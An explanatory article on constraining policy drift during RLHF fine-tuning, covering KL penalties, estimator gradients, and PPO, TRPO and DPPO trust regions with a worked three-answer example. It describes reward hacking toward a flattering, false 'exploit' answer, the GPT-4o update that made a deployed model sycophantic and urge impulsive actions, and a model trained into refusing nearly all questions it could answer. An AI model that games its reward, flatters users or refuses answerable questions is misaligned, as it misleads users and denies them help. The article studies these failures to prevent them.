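# Trust-region and likelihood constraints on policy drift when models are fine-tuned from feedback

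## Fine-tuning from feedback and how it can make a model worse

Fine-tuning from feedback trains a language model, or another AI system that chooses actions, using scores on its own outputs. The scores may come from people, from a second model that predicts people's judgements, or from a program that checks the answer. All of these scores measure quality imperfectly, so training hard to raise them tends to produce bad outputs that score well. Developers therefore often add a constraint that keeps the model close to a version they already trust. These constraints differ in what they measure and what they allow.

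### The training sequence

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in it. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability, and training changes those probabilities.

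Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT as the standard one. It starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The result is a *behaviour-cloned policy*, which for language models is called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. It has learned to imitate the demonstrations but has not yet been trained on information about which of two answers is better.

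That information comes from preference data. The SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark the ones they prefer. A reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that returns a single number, is then trained to predict these choices. The most common approach uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities because they depend only on the difference between scores.

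In the last stage, the policy answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats. InstructGPT's training used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Later recipes keep these parts and add to them. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs, and a final run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The program returns 1 for a correct answer, such as the right result to a math problem, and 0 otherwise. By 2026 some developers were training several specialist models and distilling them into one. Much of this work uses a different scorer, but training still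 moves the policy toward outputs that score highly.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the designers wanted, which nobody can compute for every possible answer. Lambert distinguishes over-optimising the proxy from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that over-optimises a proxy does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but its gains in proxy reward stop matching gains in true reward.

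People choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving the two are correlated, since traffic flows better at higher speeds. When the researchers optimised the proxy by reinforcement learning, the correlation no longer held, and commuting times were longer than under the ordinary driving policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model trained from human feedback.

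A reward model learns from preference pairs which of the SFT model's answers people like. The pairs contain little information about answers that the SFT model almost never writes, so the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations. A statistical study that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as a distribution shift, in which good predictions on the answers in the preference data do not guarantee good behaviour on the answers that the optimised policy produces. Optimisation makes the problem worse than random drift from the data would, because it favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

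More data from the old policy may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly. The fit that works best on the old policy's answers is then generally not the best one for the new policy's answers, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited reinforcement learning.

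Some proxy rewards fail much sooner than others. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge model and compared the judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 samples of each run. The policy's answers changed during training, but the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. This shows that a policy can drift from the data without making a judge's scores unreliable. However, the result covers one small policy on questions with known answers, so it does not show that judges of tone or helpfulness hold up as well.

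The *reference policy* is the fixed or slowly changing policy from which developers measure drift, often the SFT model. *Reward hacking* means optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below that of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold and add a condition on how well the proxy initially tracked the true reward. A policy that only improves less than its designers hoped does not meet this definition. *Harmful drift* is a broader term for any movement away from the reference policy that lowers the true reward or damages conduct the training was not meant to change, as when a model gets better at mathematics but stops refusing dangerous requests.

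A version of this problem occurred in a deployed product in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it served in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on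 the same thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault in those ratings. In another statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It did not describe what limits on drift, if any, it had used in training, so the episode is evidence about the risks of proxy rewards but not about how well such limits work.

### Three answers to one prompt

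We can use a small invented example to compare the constraints on equal terms. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The plain answer is adequate, the careful answer is better, and the exploit is an answer that the scorer badly overrates, such as confident flattery with false claims.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
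| Careful | 0.299 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 10 | −10 |

The proxy matches the true reward on 99.9% of the reference policy's answers. The policy's average true reward is 0.70 × 1 + 0.299 × 3 + 0.001 × (−10) = 1.587, and its average proxy reward is about 1.61. Someone who checked the proxy on a few hundred sampled answers would probably find no errors.

If training maximises the average proxy reward with no constraint, the best policy gives the exploit every time. The average is the sum of each answer's probability times its score, so it is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest score. The proxy reward is then 10, but the true reward falls from 1.59 at the start of training to −10.

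Training favours the careful answer before it favours the exploit. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the push on each answer is its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Initially, this is about −0.42 for the plain answer, +0.42 for the careful one and +0.008 for the exploit, which scores highest but rarely appears. The careful answer therefore gains first, and the true reward climbs to nearly 3. Once the careful answer dominates, only the exploit scores above the average, and with enough further training it becomes dominant instead. A developer who stopped early would have a better model than the reference, but could not tell when to stop from the proxy reward, because it rises throughout training.

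### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Limiting drift requires a way to measure it. Let p(y) be the *likelihood* of answer y under the trained policy, meaning the probability that the policy gives that answer, and let q(y) be its likelihood under the reference policy. Whole answers have tiny likelihoods, so practitioners work with the negative log-likelihood, −ln q(y), which is 0 for an answer the reference policy is certain to give and grows as the answer becomes less probable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Under the reference policy, the plain answer has a negative log-likelihood of 0.36 nats, the careful one 1.21 and the exploit 6.91.

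*Entropy* is the average negative log-likelihood of a policy's outputs under that policy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). It measures how varied the outputs are, and a policy that always gives the same answer has entropy 0.

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of two policies' probabilities. It is zero when they agree on every answer and positive otherwise, and it depends on which policy supplies the answers for the average:

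- Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's outputs: Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)].
- Forward KL averages over the reference policy's outputs: Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)].

Reverse KL is large when the trained policy often produces text that the reference policy rarely would, whereas forward KL is large when the trained policy rarely produces text that the reference policy often does. Lambert reports that most training from human feedback uses reverse KL as its penalty. It is convenient to estimate because the samples already come from the policy being trained.

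Splitting the logarithm in the reverse KL gives an identity that connects constraints on KL with constraints on likelihood:

reverse KL = −Σ p(y) ln q(y) − H(p)

Reverse KL equals the average negative log-likelihood of the policy's answers under the reference, minus the policy's entropy. It can grow because the policy's answers become less likely under the reference or less varied. Lambert splits forward KL the same way, with the demonstration data in place of the reference. The entropy term is then that of the data, which training cannot change, so minimising forward KL is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

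Five policies for the three-answer prompt show how the measures differ. The brackets give the probabilities of the plain answer, the careful answer and the exploit, in that order.

| Policy | True reward | Negative log-likelihood under the reference | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.70, 0.299, 0.001) | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Always plain (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | infinite |
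| Some exploit (0.60, 0.299, 0.101) | 0.49 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Nearly always careful (0.01, 0.989, 0.001) | 2.97 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| Always exploit (0, 0, 1) | −10 | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 | infinite |

A policy that always gives the plain answer writes *more* likely text than the reference policy does, but its reverse KL is still 0.36, entirely because it has lost variety. A policy that gives the exploit one time in ten has almost the same reverse KL but earns less than half as much true reward. The best policy in the table has a higher reverse KL than either. Divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, but its formula does not include the rewards that determine whether the move was good.

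### What a constraint can limit

Some constraints limit the policy's total distance from a reference policy, called the anchor. A *KL penalty* reduces the reward by β times the policy's KL divergence from the anchor, where the designer chooses β. A *KL budget* caps that divergence at a set value. Both use the same anchor throughout training unless the developers change it.

Other methods limit the size of a single update. Each update must keep the policy within a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the update to be considered safe. The next update has a new region centered on the new policy. This keeps training stable, because each update relies on samples from the policy just before it. But it doesn't limit the total change, so a thousand small updates can still move the policy to the exploit. Lambert notes that language-model training often takes only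 one gradient step per batch of samples. The usual limit on the update then never takes effect, and the KL penalty provides most of the restraint.

A constraint can also apply to the likelihood of particular outputs or data. A *likelihood constraint* requires that what the trained policy writes be sufficiently probable under the reference policy. A floor of 0.01 on each answer would rule out the exploit but let the policy give the careful answer every time, with no penalty for lost variety. A *likelihood term* is an added loss that keeps chosen data, such as demonstrations, probable under the trained policy. InstructGPT's developers used one on ordinary pretraining text to repair losses on public language benchmarks. Such a term protects the chosen data but largely leaves the policy free to distribute the remaining probability among other outputs. If the plain answer is the protected demonstration,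 the policy that gives the exploit one time in ten still assigns the plain answer a probability of 0.60, against 0.70 at the start, so the added loss would barely change.

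## The KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy

The usual constraint in training from human feedback subtracts β times the reverse KL from the proxy reward, measuring the KL against the same reference policy throughout training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite an early version from 2017 by Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" of models that generate sequences. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained to predict which texts people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues used that recipe for summaries in 2020, and InstructGPT's developers used it for following instructions in 2022. Some newer recipes omit the penalty. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, removed it from a method for training on mathematics problems to save computation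 and encourage exploration.

### The objective and the policy that maximises it

Let p be the trained policy, q the reference policy and r the proxy reward. The objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum is the average proxy reward and the second is the reverse KL, so β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of divergence. At β = 4, a policy one nat away from the reference needs an average proxy reward four points higher than the reference's to match it on the objective.

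A little rearranging gives the best policy. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms q(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 across all answers. Call their total Z and divide each term by it:

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now p\* is a proper policy, and the objective becomes

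J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p\*)

Z does not depend on p, and the KL is zero only when p equals p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Training under the penalty amounts to moving p as close as possible to this target.

For any two answers a and b, the target policy's odds of a over b are the reference's odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the target, which is convenient because preference data don't determine that constant. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. An answer with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its score. But language models assign almost every string some probability, and the exponential can turn a very small probability into a large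 one.

### The running example at three strengths

For the three-answer prompt at β = 4, the unscaled terms are 0.70 × exp(1/4) = 0.899 for the plain answer, 0.299 × exp(3/4) = 0.633 for the careful one and 0.001 × exp(10/4) = 0.012 for the exploit. Dividing each by their total, 1.544, gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| Policy | Plain | Careful | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | Reverse KL |
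|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.008 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 0.04 |
| β = 2 | 0.437 | 0.507 | 0.056 | 2.52 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| β = 1 | 0.064 | 0.201 | 0.736 | 8.02 | −6.69 | 4.62 |

The reference policy gives the careful answer 299 times as often as the exploit, but the exploit scores seven points more. The target policy therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the careful answer by exp(7/β), which is about 6 at β = 4, 33 at β = 2 and 1,097 at β = 1. At β = 4 the penalty works as intended and the policy improves on the reference, but at β = 1 the policy gives the exploit three times out of four.

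The true reward peaks at about 1.74 near β = 3.5. Below about β = 2.3, it is lower than the reference policy's 1.59, which meets the definition of reward hacking. A developer watching the proxy reward would see neither point, because the proxy reward rises steadily as β falls. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the direction still depends on the proxy reward, so no β produces the policy that is nearly always careful. That policy earns a true reward of 2.97 at a KL of 1.14 nats, while the penalised optimum with the same KL gives the exploit 21% of the time and earns about −0.4.

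Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* that if the score is wrong by at most ε on every answer, the KL between the target for the correct scores and the target for the erroneous ones is at most 2ε/β. Under the same condition, the probability of any set of answers differs between the two targets by at most ½(exp(2ε/β) − 1). With ε = 0.1 and β = 4, the second limit is 2.6 percentage points. In the running example, however, the scorer misjudges the exploit by 20 points, so the KL bound is 10 nats, which is too loose to be useful. Because the bound depends on the largest error on any answer, it is little help with a scorer that is right 99.9% of the time and badly wrong on the rest.

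### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule updates a prior distribution by multiplying each possibility's probability by the strength of the evidence for it and then rescaling. The formula for p\* has this form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, which makes p\* the posterior. Training then performs variational inference, searching the policies a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior in KL.

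This reading explains why the penalty helps even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Researchers had already observed the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation and dialogue systems. With the penalty, the best policy is a posterior that spreads its probability over many answers, as the prior did. Korbak and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises a reward. As evidence, they cite a related method that minimises forward KL to a similar target and gets comparable results, although it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

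On the Bayesian reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as taking the score as absolute truth. But Bayes' rule does not correct for false evidence. The exploit's score of 10 is false evidence, and at β = 1 it outweighs a prior of one in a thousand. The reading therefore justifies the form of the penalty if we already know how much we trust the reward, but it does not determine how much we should trust it.

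Korbak and colleagues concede that the formal result offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during the training that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the result applies when developers use no explicit penalty and instead stop training once the KL reaches a threshold.

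The Bayesian view does distinguish two kinds of failure. A developer can choose a bad target, as with β = 1 above, where perfect training would produce exactly the bad policy. Training can also miss a good target, and one possible reason is that nobody can compute the KL exactly for a language model.

### Estimating the KL from samples

The exact KL is a sum over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from answers the policy has just generated. The log-ratio of a whole answer, ln [p(y)/q(y)], is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The program runs both models on the answer, computes each token's log-ratio and subtracts β times it from that token's reward. As *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes, this turns a single score for the whole answer into a separate reward for each token.

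Practitioners commonly use three estimates, called K1, K2 and K3 after a 2020 note by Schulman. The table shows them for the earlier policy that gives the exploit one time in ten, with output probabilities (0.60, 0.299, 0.101) and a true KL of 0.37 nats. In the table, x = q/p for the sampled output.

| Estimate | Formula | If the sample is plain | If careful | If the exploit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
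| K1 | −ln x | −0.15 | 0 | 4.62 | 0.37 |
| K2 | ½(ln x)² | 0.01 | 0 | 10.65 | 1.08 |
| K3 | x − 1 − ln x | 0.01 | 0 | 3.63 | 0.37 |

K1 is unbiased (correct on average), but it varies a lot between samples. A batch of five answers from this policy contains no exploit 59% of the time, and K1 then gives zero or a negative number, although a true KL is never negative. Some software replaces negative values with zero, which reduces the variation but makes the average too high. K3 adds a term that averages zero, so it is also unbiased, and it is never negative and usually varies less. K2 is accurate when the two policies are close, but here it is nearly three times too high.

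*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes an alternative estimator that replaces part of the sampling with an exact average. It is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than K1's. In a test that fine-tuned a model to control the sentiment of its text, the corresponding gradient estimator made training more stable and more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

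### Correct estimates with wrong gradients

Training uses the gradient of the KL, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the KL fastest. Changing the parameters affects the KL by altering both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Software differentiates an estimate of the KL after the samples have been drawn, so the result omits the second effect. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences for each estimate in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

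- Differentiating K1 gives a gradient that averages zero. It adds noise and no restraint at all.
- Differentiating K2 gives the correct gradient, although K2 is biased as a value.
- Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of the *forward* KL.

K1, the log-ratio, works if the program subtracts it from the reward without differentiating through it. The reinforcement learning update then multiplies the log-ratio by the gradient of ln p, and the average of that product is the gradient of the reverse KL.

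Mistakenly using forward KL instead of reverse KL changes the optimal policy. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward-KL penalty as p(y) = β q(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example at β = 4, this policy gives the exploit 52% of the time, compared with 0.8% under reverse KL, and its true reward is −4.4 instead of 1.73. Forward KL penalises the policy for abandoning the plain and careful answers but hardly at all for adding an answer that the reference almost never gives.

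The effect also appears at individual tokens. Zhou and colleagues write the differentiated penalty as (1 − q/p) times the gradient of the token's log-probability. If training has made a token far more probable than it was under the reference, this factor levels off at 1, whereas the correct factor, ln(p/q), keeps growing. If training has made the token far less probable, the factor becomes a very large negative number. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies such tokens as a problem for the uncorrected K3. The developers multiplied K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy that wrote the sample, which removes the bias in the token-level gradient.

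In a long answer, an early token affects which tokens come later and therefore how much KL they add. Tang and Munos show that a loss computed separately at each token ignores this effect, so even a correct token-level gradient is only part of the full gradient. To correct this, they multiply each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer.

Differentiating K3 is standard in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, nearly every GRPO implementation contains this mistake. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

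| Estimate and where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1, in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1, in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3, in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3, in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Both stable versions trained well, but K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At β = 0.05, the relative gain in accuracy for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the other subjects. The reward in these runs came from checking the final answer, which leaves a policy little to exploit, so the results are good evidence about accuracy and stability but don't test whether the correct gradient prevents more reward hacking.

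Many large training runs keep updating the policy while older copies are still generating answers. None of the four versions then gives the correct gradient for a whole answer, but Shah and colleagues found that the two stable versions still steadied runs that became unstable with no penalty. Developers who want K3's low variance can also combine estimates. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version that uses K3 for the value and K2 for the gradient, which is correct when the samples come from the current policy. For developers who intend to use forward KL, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives an estimate whose value and gradient are both unbiased.

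### Penalties and enforced budgets

With a fixed penalty coefficient β, the amount of divergence depends on the scores, whereas a KL budget fixes that amount directly. The two are interchangeable for any one set of scores. For example, the best policy within a budget of 0.29 nats is also the best policy at β = 2. They give different results when the scores change. Suppose that the scorer's error gets worse and the exploit scores 20 instead of 10. With β still at 4, the exploit's probability rises to 8.8%, the KL rises from 0.04 to 0.34 nats and the true reward drops to 0.78. Raising β to about 6.6 would hold the KL at 0.04 nats, keeping the exploit's probability at 1.6% and the true reward at 1.55, slightly below that of the reference policy.

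Developers can approximate a KL budget by adjusting β during training. After each update, the program subtracts the target from the measured KL and adds a small multiple of the difference to β, so β rises when the KL is above the target and falls when it is below, though never below zero. Adjusting β may also help because one value rarely suits every case. DeepSeek's developers, for example, found that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths.

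Dong and colleagues found in simulated robot control that an adaptive penalty can still miss its target. They fine-tuned flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through many small steps, using a learned critic that estimates each action's future reward. With a fixed penalty strength, the training loss on one task grew above 10²⁰ and the success rate fell from over 80% to near zero.

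They then compared two ways to hold the KL at 0.1 with an adaptive weight. The first added the weighted KL to the training loss as a penalty. The realised KL rose well above the target, and success rates fell. The second, their own method, applied the weight during sampling, where it scales down how strongly the critic can steer each step. This kept the KL close to 0.1. The same difference appeared on three tasks and at six budgets. They attribute it to the critic's signal, which competes with a penalty in the loss and outweighs it when strong enough.

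The remedy relies on the step-by-step sampling of flow policies, so it does not carry over directly to models that generate tokens, but the warning is more general. Adjusting β toward a KL target does not guarantee that training will meet it, so a developer needs to measure the KL that training actually reaches. Limits on single updates don't guarantee it either, because they are measured from the latest policy rather than the fixed reference.

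### When the penalty stops pulling

A KL penalty can be large and still have almost no effect on training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for training with a reward meant to discourage false answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points, and declining to answer earns 0. The best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 82% if a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. But a model trained on this reward with a KL penalty can learn to decline almost every question, including ones it can answer.

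Let a be the probability that the model answers and v its log-odds, ln [a/(1 − a)], which is the quantity that training adjusts. Let v₀ be the log-odds under the reference policy. The gradient of the reverse KL with respect to v is

a(1 − a)(v − v₀)

The reward's gradient also contains the factor a(1 − a), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Suppose the reference answers 88% of questions. When the trained model answers half of them, the penalty's gradient toward the reference is about 0.50β. When it answers one in ten thousand, that gradient is only about 0.001β, even though the KL is close to its maximum of 2.1 nats. The reward and penalty gradients are then both close to zero, so the model stays where it is.

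This collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, declining is an action the policy chooses, and the prompts share parameters, so that training on hard questions lowers the answer rate on easy ones. The average training reward rises toward zero during the collapse because the model makes fewer mistakes, so the usual reward chart appears to show progress.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They restricted the model's first token to two options, one for answering and one for refusing. On 500 held-out questions from the group it usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed the reward signal from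 the hard questions but kept the KL penalty. A single run of a 7B model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 updates and then recovered.

A forward-KL penalty would have kept pulling the model back toward the reference, because the penalty grows without limit as the model stops producing something the reference often produces. But forward KL allowed the exploit in the three-answer example, so the better choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about the model gaining new behaviour or losing existing behaviour.

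The paper's remedy keeps the penalty unchanged and changes the task. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and training rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. The developer then decides at deployment which low-confidence answers to withhold. In the 1.5B model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to around 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The experiments used one model family and a mix of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Refusals in free text, where no single token decides whether the model answers, remain untested.

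## Limits on each update, and reference policies that move

Trust-region methods limit each update because the update is based on answers generated by the previous policy, and those answers are poor evidence about a policy that behaves very differently.

### Why old answers mislead about a new policy

A policy-gradient method uses a batch of scored answers to estimate how the average score would respond to a small change in the model's parameters. Sampling is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the answers come from an older version of the policy. To correct for this, the program multiplies the contribution of each answer y by π(y)/μ(y), where μ is the policy that generated the answer and π is the current policy. The corrected estimate is right on average, but large ratios make it unreliable.

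Suppose the reference policy in the running example writes a batch of 500 answers, and we use them to estimate the average proxy reward of the policy that gives the exploit 10% of the time. The true average is 2.51. About 61% of such batches contain no exploit and give an estimate of about 1.50. If the batch contains one exploit, that answer gets a weight of 101 and the estimate rises to about 3.52. No batch gives an estimate close to 2.51. If the new policy gave the exploit only 0.12% of the time, the weight would be 1.2, and one exploit would shift the estimate by only 0.02.

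Long answers add another difficulty because a different early token can leave the new policy continuing a text that the old policy may never have written. If so, the batch contains no evidence about how well such continuations score.

### The bound behind conservative policy iteration and TRPO

Reinforcement learning theory makes this precise with states and actions. In a language model, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected gain from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, credit Kakade and Langford's 2002 work with an exact identity for the difference in total reward between two policies:

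η(π) − η(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average advantage over the states and actions that π produces

Here η is a policy's expected total reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the average advantage is not negative, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. The catch is that the average runs over states that the *new* policy visits, and nobody has data from that policy yet. Trust-region methods substitute the states that the old policy visited. This gives a surrogate gain L(π), which they can estimate from the existing batch. Schulman and colleagues bounded the resulting error in 2015:

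η(π) − η(μ) ≥ L(π) − [2ξγ/(1 − γ)²] × D²

In this bound, ξ is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and D is the largest *total variation* between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For small changes, the surrogate gain grows in proportion to D, while the subtracted term grows with D². A small enough step in a direction that increases the surrogate therefore guarantees an improvement.

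Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration takes such steps by mixing a small share α of a new policy into the old one, which keeps D at or below α. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, 2015) searches for the policy with the highest surrogate gain among those within a set divergence δ of the old one. It can limit KL instead of total variation because D² is at most half the KL.

The bound guarantees improvement only for very small steps. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the subtracted term is 1.98 for a step that moves 1% of the probability, while the largest possible surrogate gain is 2. The bound gives a reason to limit divergence, but in practice the developer has to choose δ by experiment.

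### PPO's clipped ratio

TRPO needs information about the curvature of the objective, which is hard to compute for large networks. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses ordinary gradient steps. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio r of the token's new probability to its old one and maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces r with the nearest value in the allowed range. The objective stops growing once r rises above 1 + ε if the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if the advantage is negative. GRPO uses the same clipping rule.

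We can treat each answer in the running example as a single token and set ε to 0.2. The careful answer scores above the average, so the objective rewards raising its probability from 0.299, but only up to 0.359. The plain answer scores below the average, so the objective rewards lowering its probability from 0.70, but only down to 0.56. Lowering it that far frees 0.14 of probability, and most of this goes to the careful answer, which can end up near 0.44. Its ratio is then 1.47, above the limit of 1.2. Clipping does not bring the ratio back into range, because it only removes the incentive to move it further out.

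This weakness matters most when the policy has moved far from the one that generated the samples. In *QUATRO*, Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026) tested GSPO, a variant that clips one ratio for the whole answer. They raised the learning rate tenfold in one test and reused each batch for up to five updates in another. Both changes made training unstable, and the share of clipped samples rose sharply at the same time.

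### Trust regions revised for language models

The 2015 bound does not cover the usual language-model setting, in which a reward for the whole answer arrives at the end and nobody discounts it. Then γ = 1, and the bound divides by zero. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for answers of at most T tokens:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1) × D²

J is the average reward, L′ is a matching surrogate gain and ξ is now the largest reward in absolute value. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξTD, so this version can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that means no next-token distribution may move by more than about 0.001.

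Qi and colleagues also prove a version that subtracts 4ξS, where S is the sum of the total variation at each token, averaged over the old policy's answers. This bound is much tighter when an update changes only a few tokens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an update moves 0.05 of the probability at one token in a 1,000-token answer, the first version subtracts 4,995, which makes it useless, while the second subtracts 0.2. But the surrogate gain can never exceed 2ξS, so the second version limits how much harm an update can do without guaranteeing that the update helps.

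Their practical argument is that PPO limits the wrong quantity. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual range. Raising a rare token's probability is often useful, because rare tokens can begin new lines of reasoning. Rare tokens also have noisy ratios even before training, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

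Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) drops a token from the update only when the update would push its probability further from the old value and an estimate of the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold. The estimate that needs the least computation treats the sampled token and all other tokens as two outcomes, so the divergence is the change in the sampled token's probability. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, DPPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more stably and efficiently than GRPO.

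PPO's ratio clipping slows the growth of rare good answers, but it also slows rare exploits, and DPPO gives up that protection. If every update stopped at a ratio of 1.2, the exploit would need 26 updates to rise from a probability of 0.001 to 0.101. A limit of 0.1 on total variation allows that change in one update, and the true reward falls from 1.59 to 0.49. The AIME24 result comes from problems with checkable answers, where exploits are less of a concern, so it doesn't show which limit is safer with a learned reward model.

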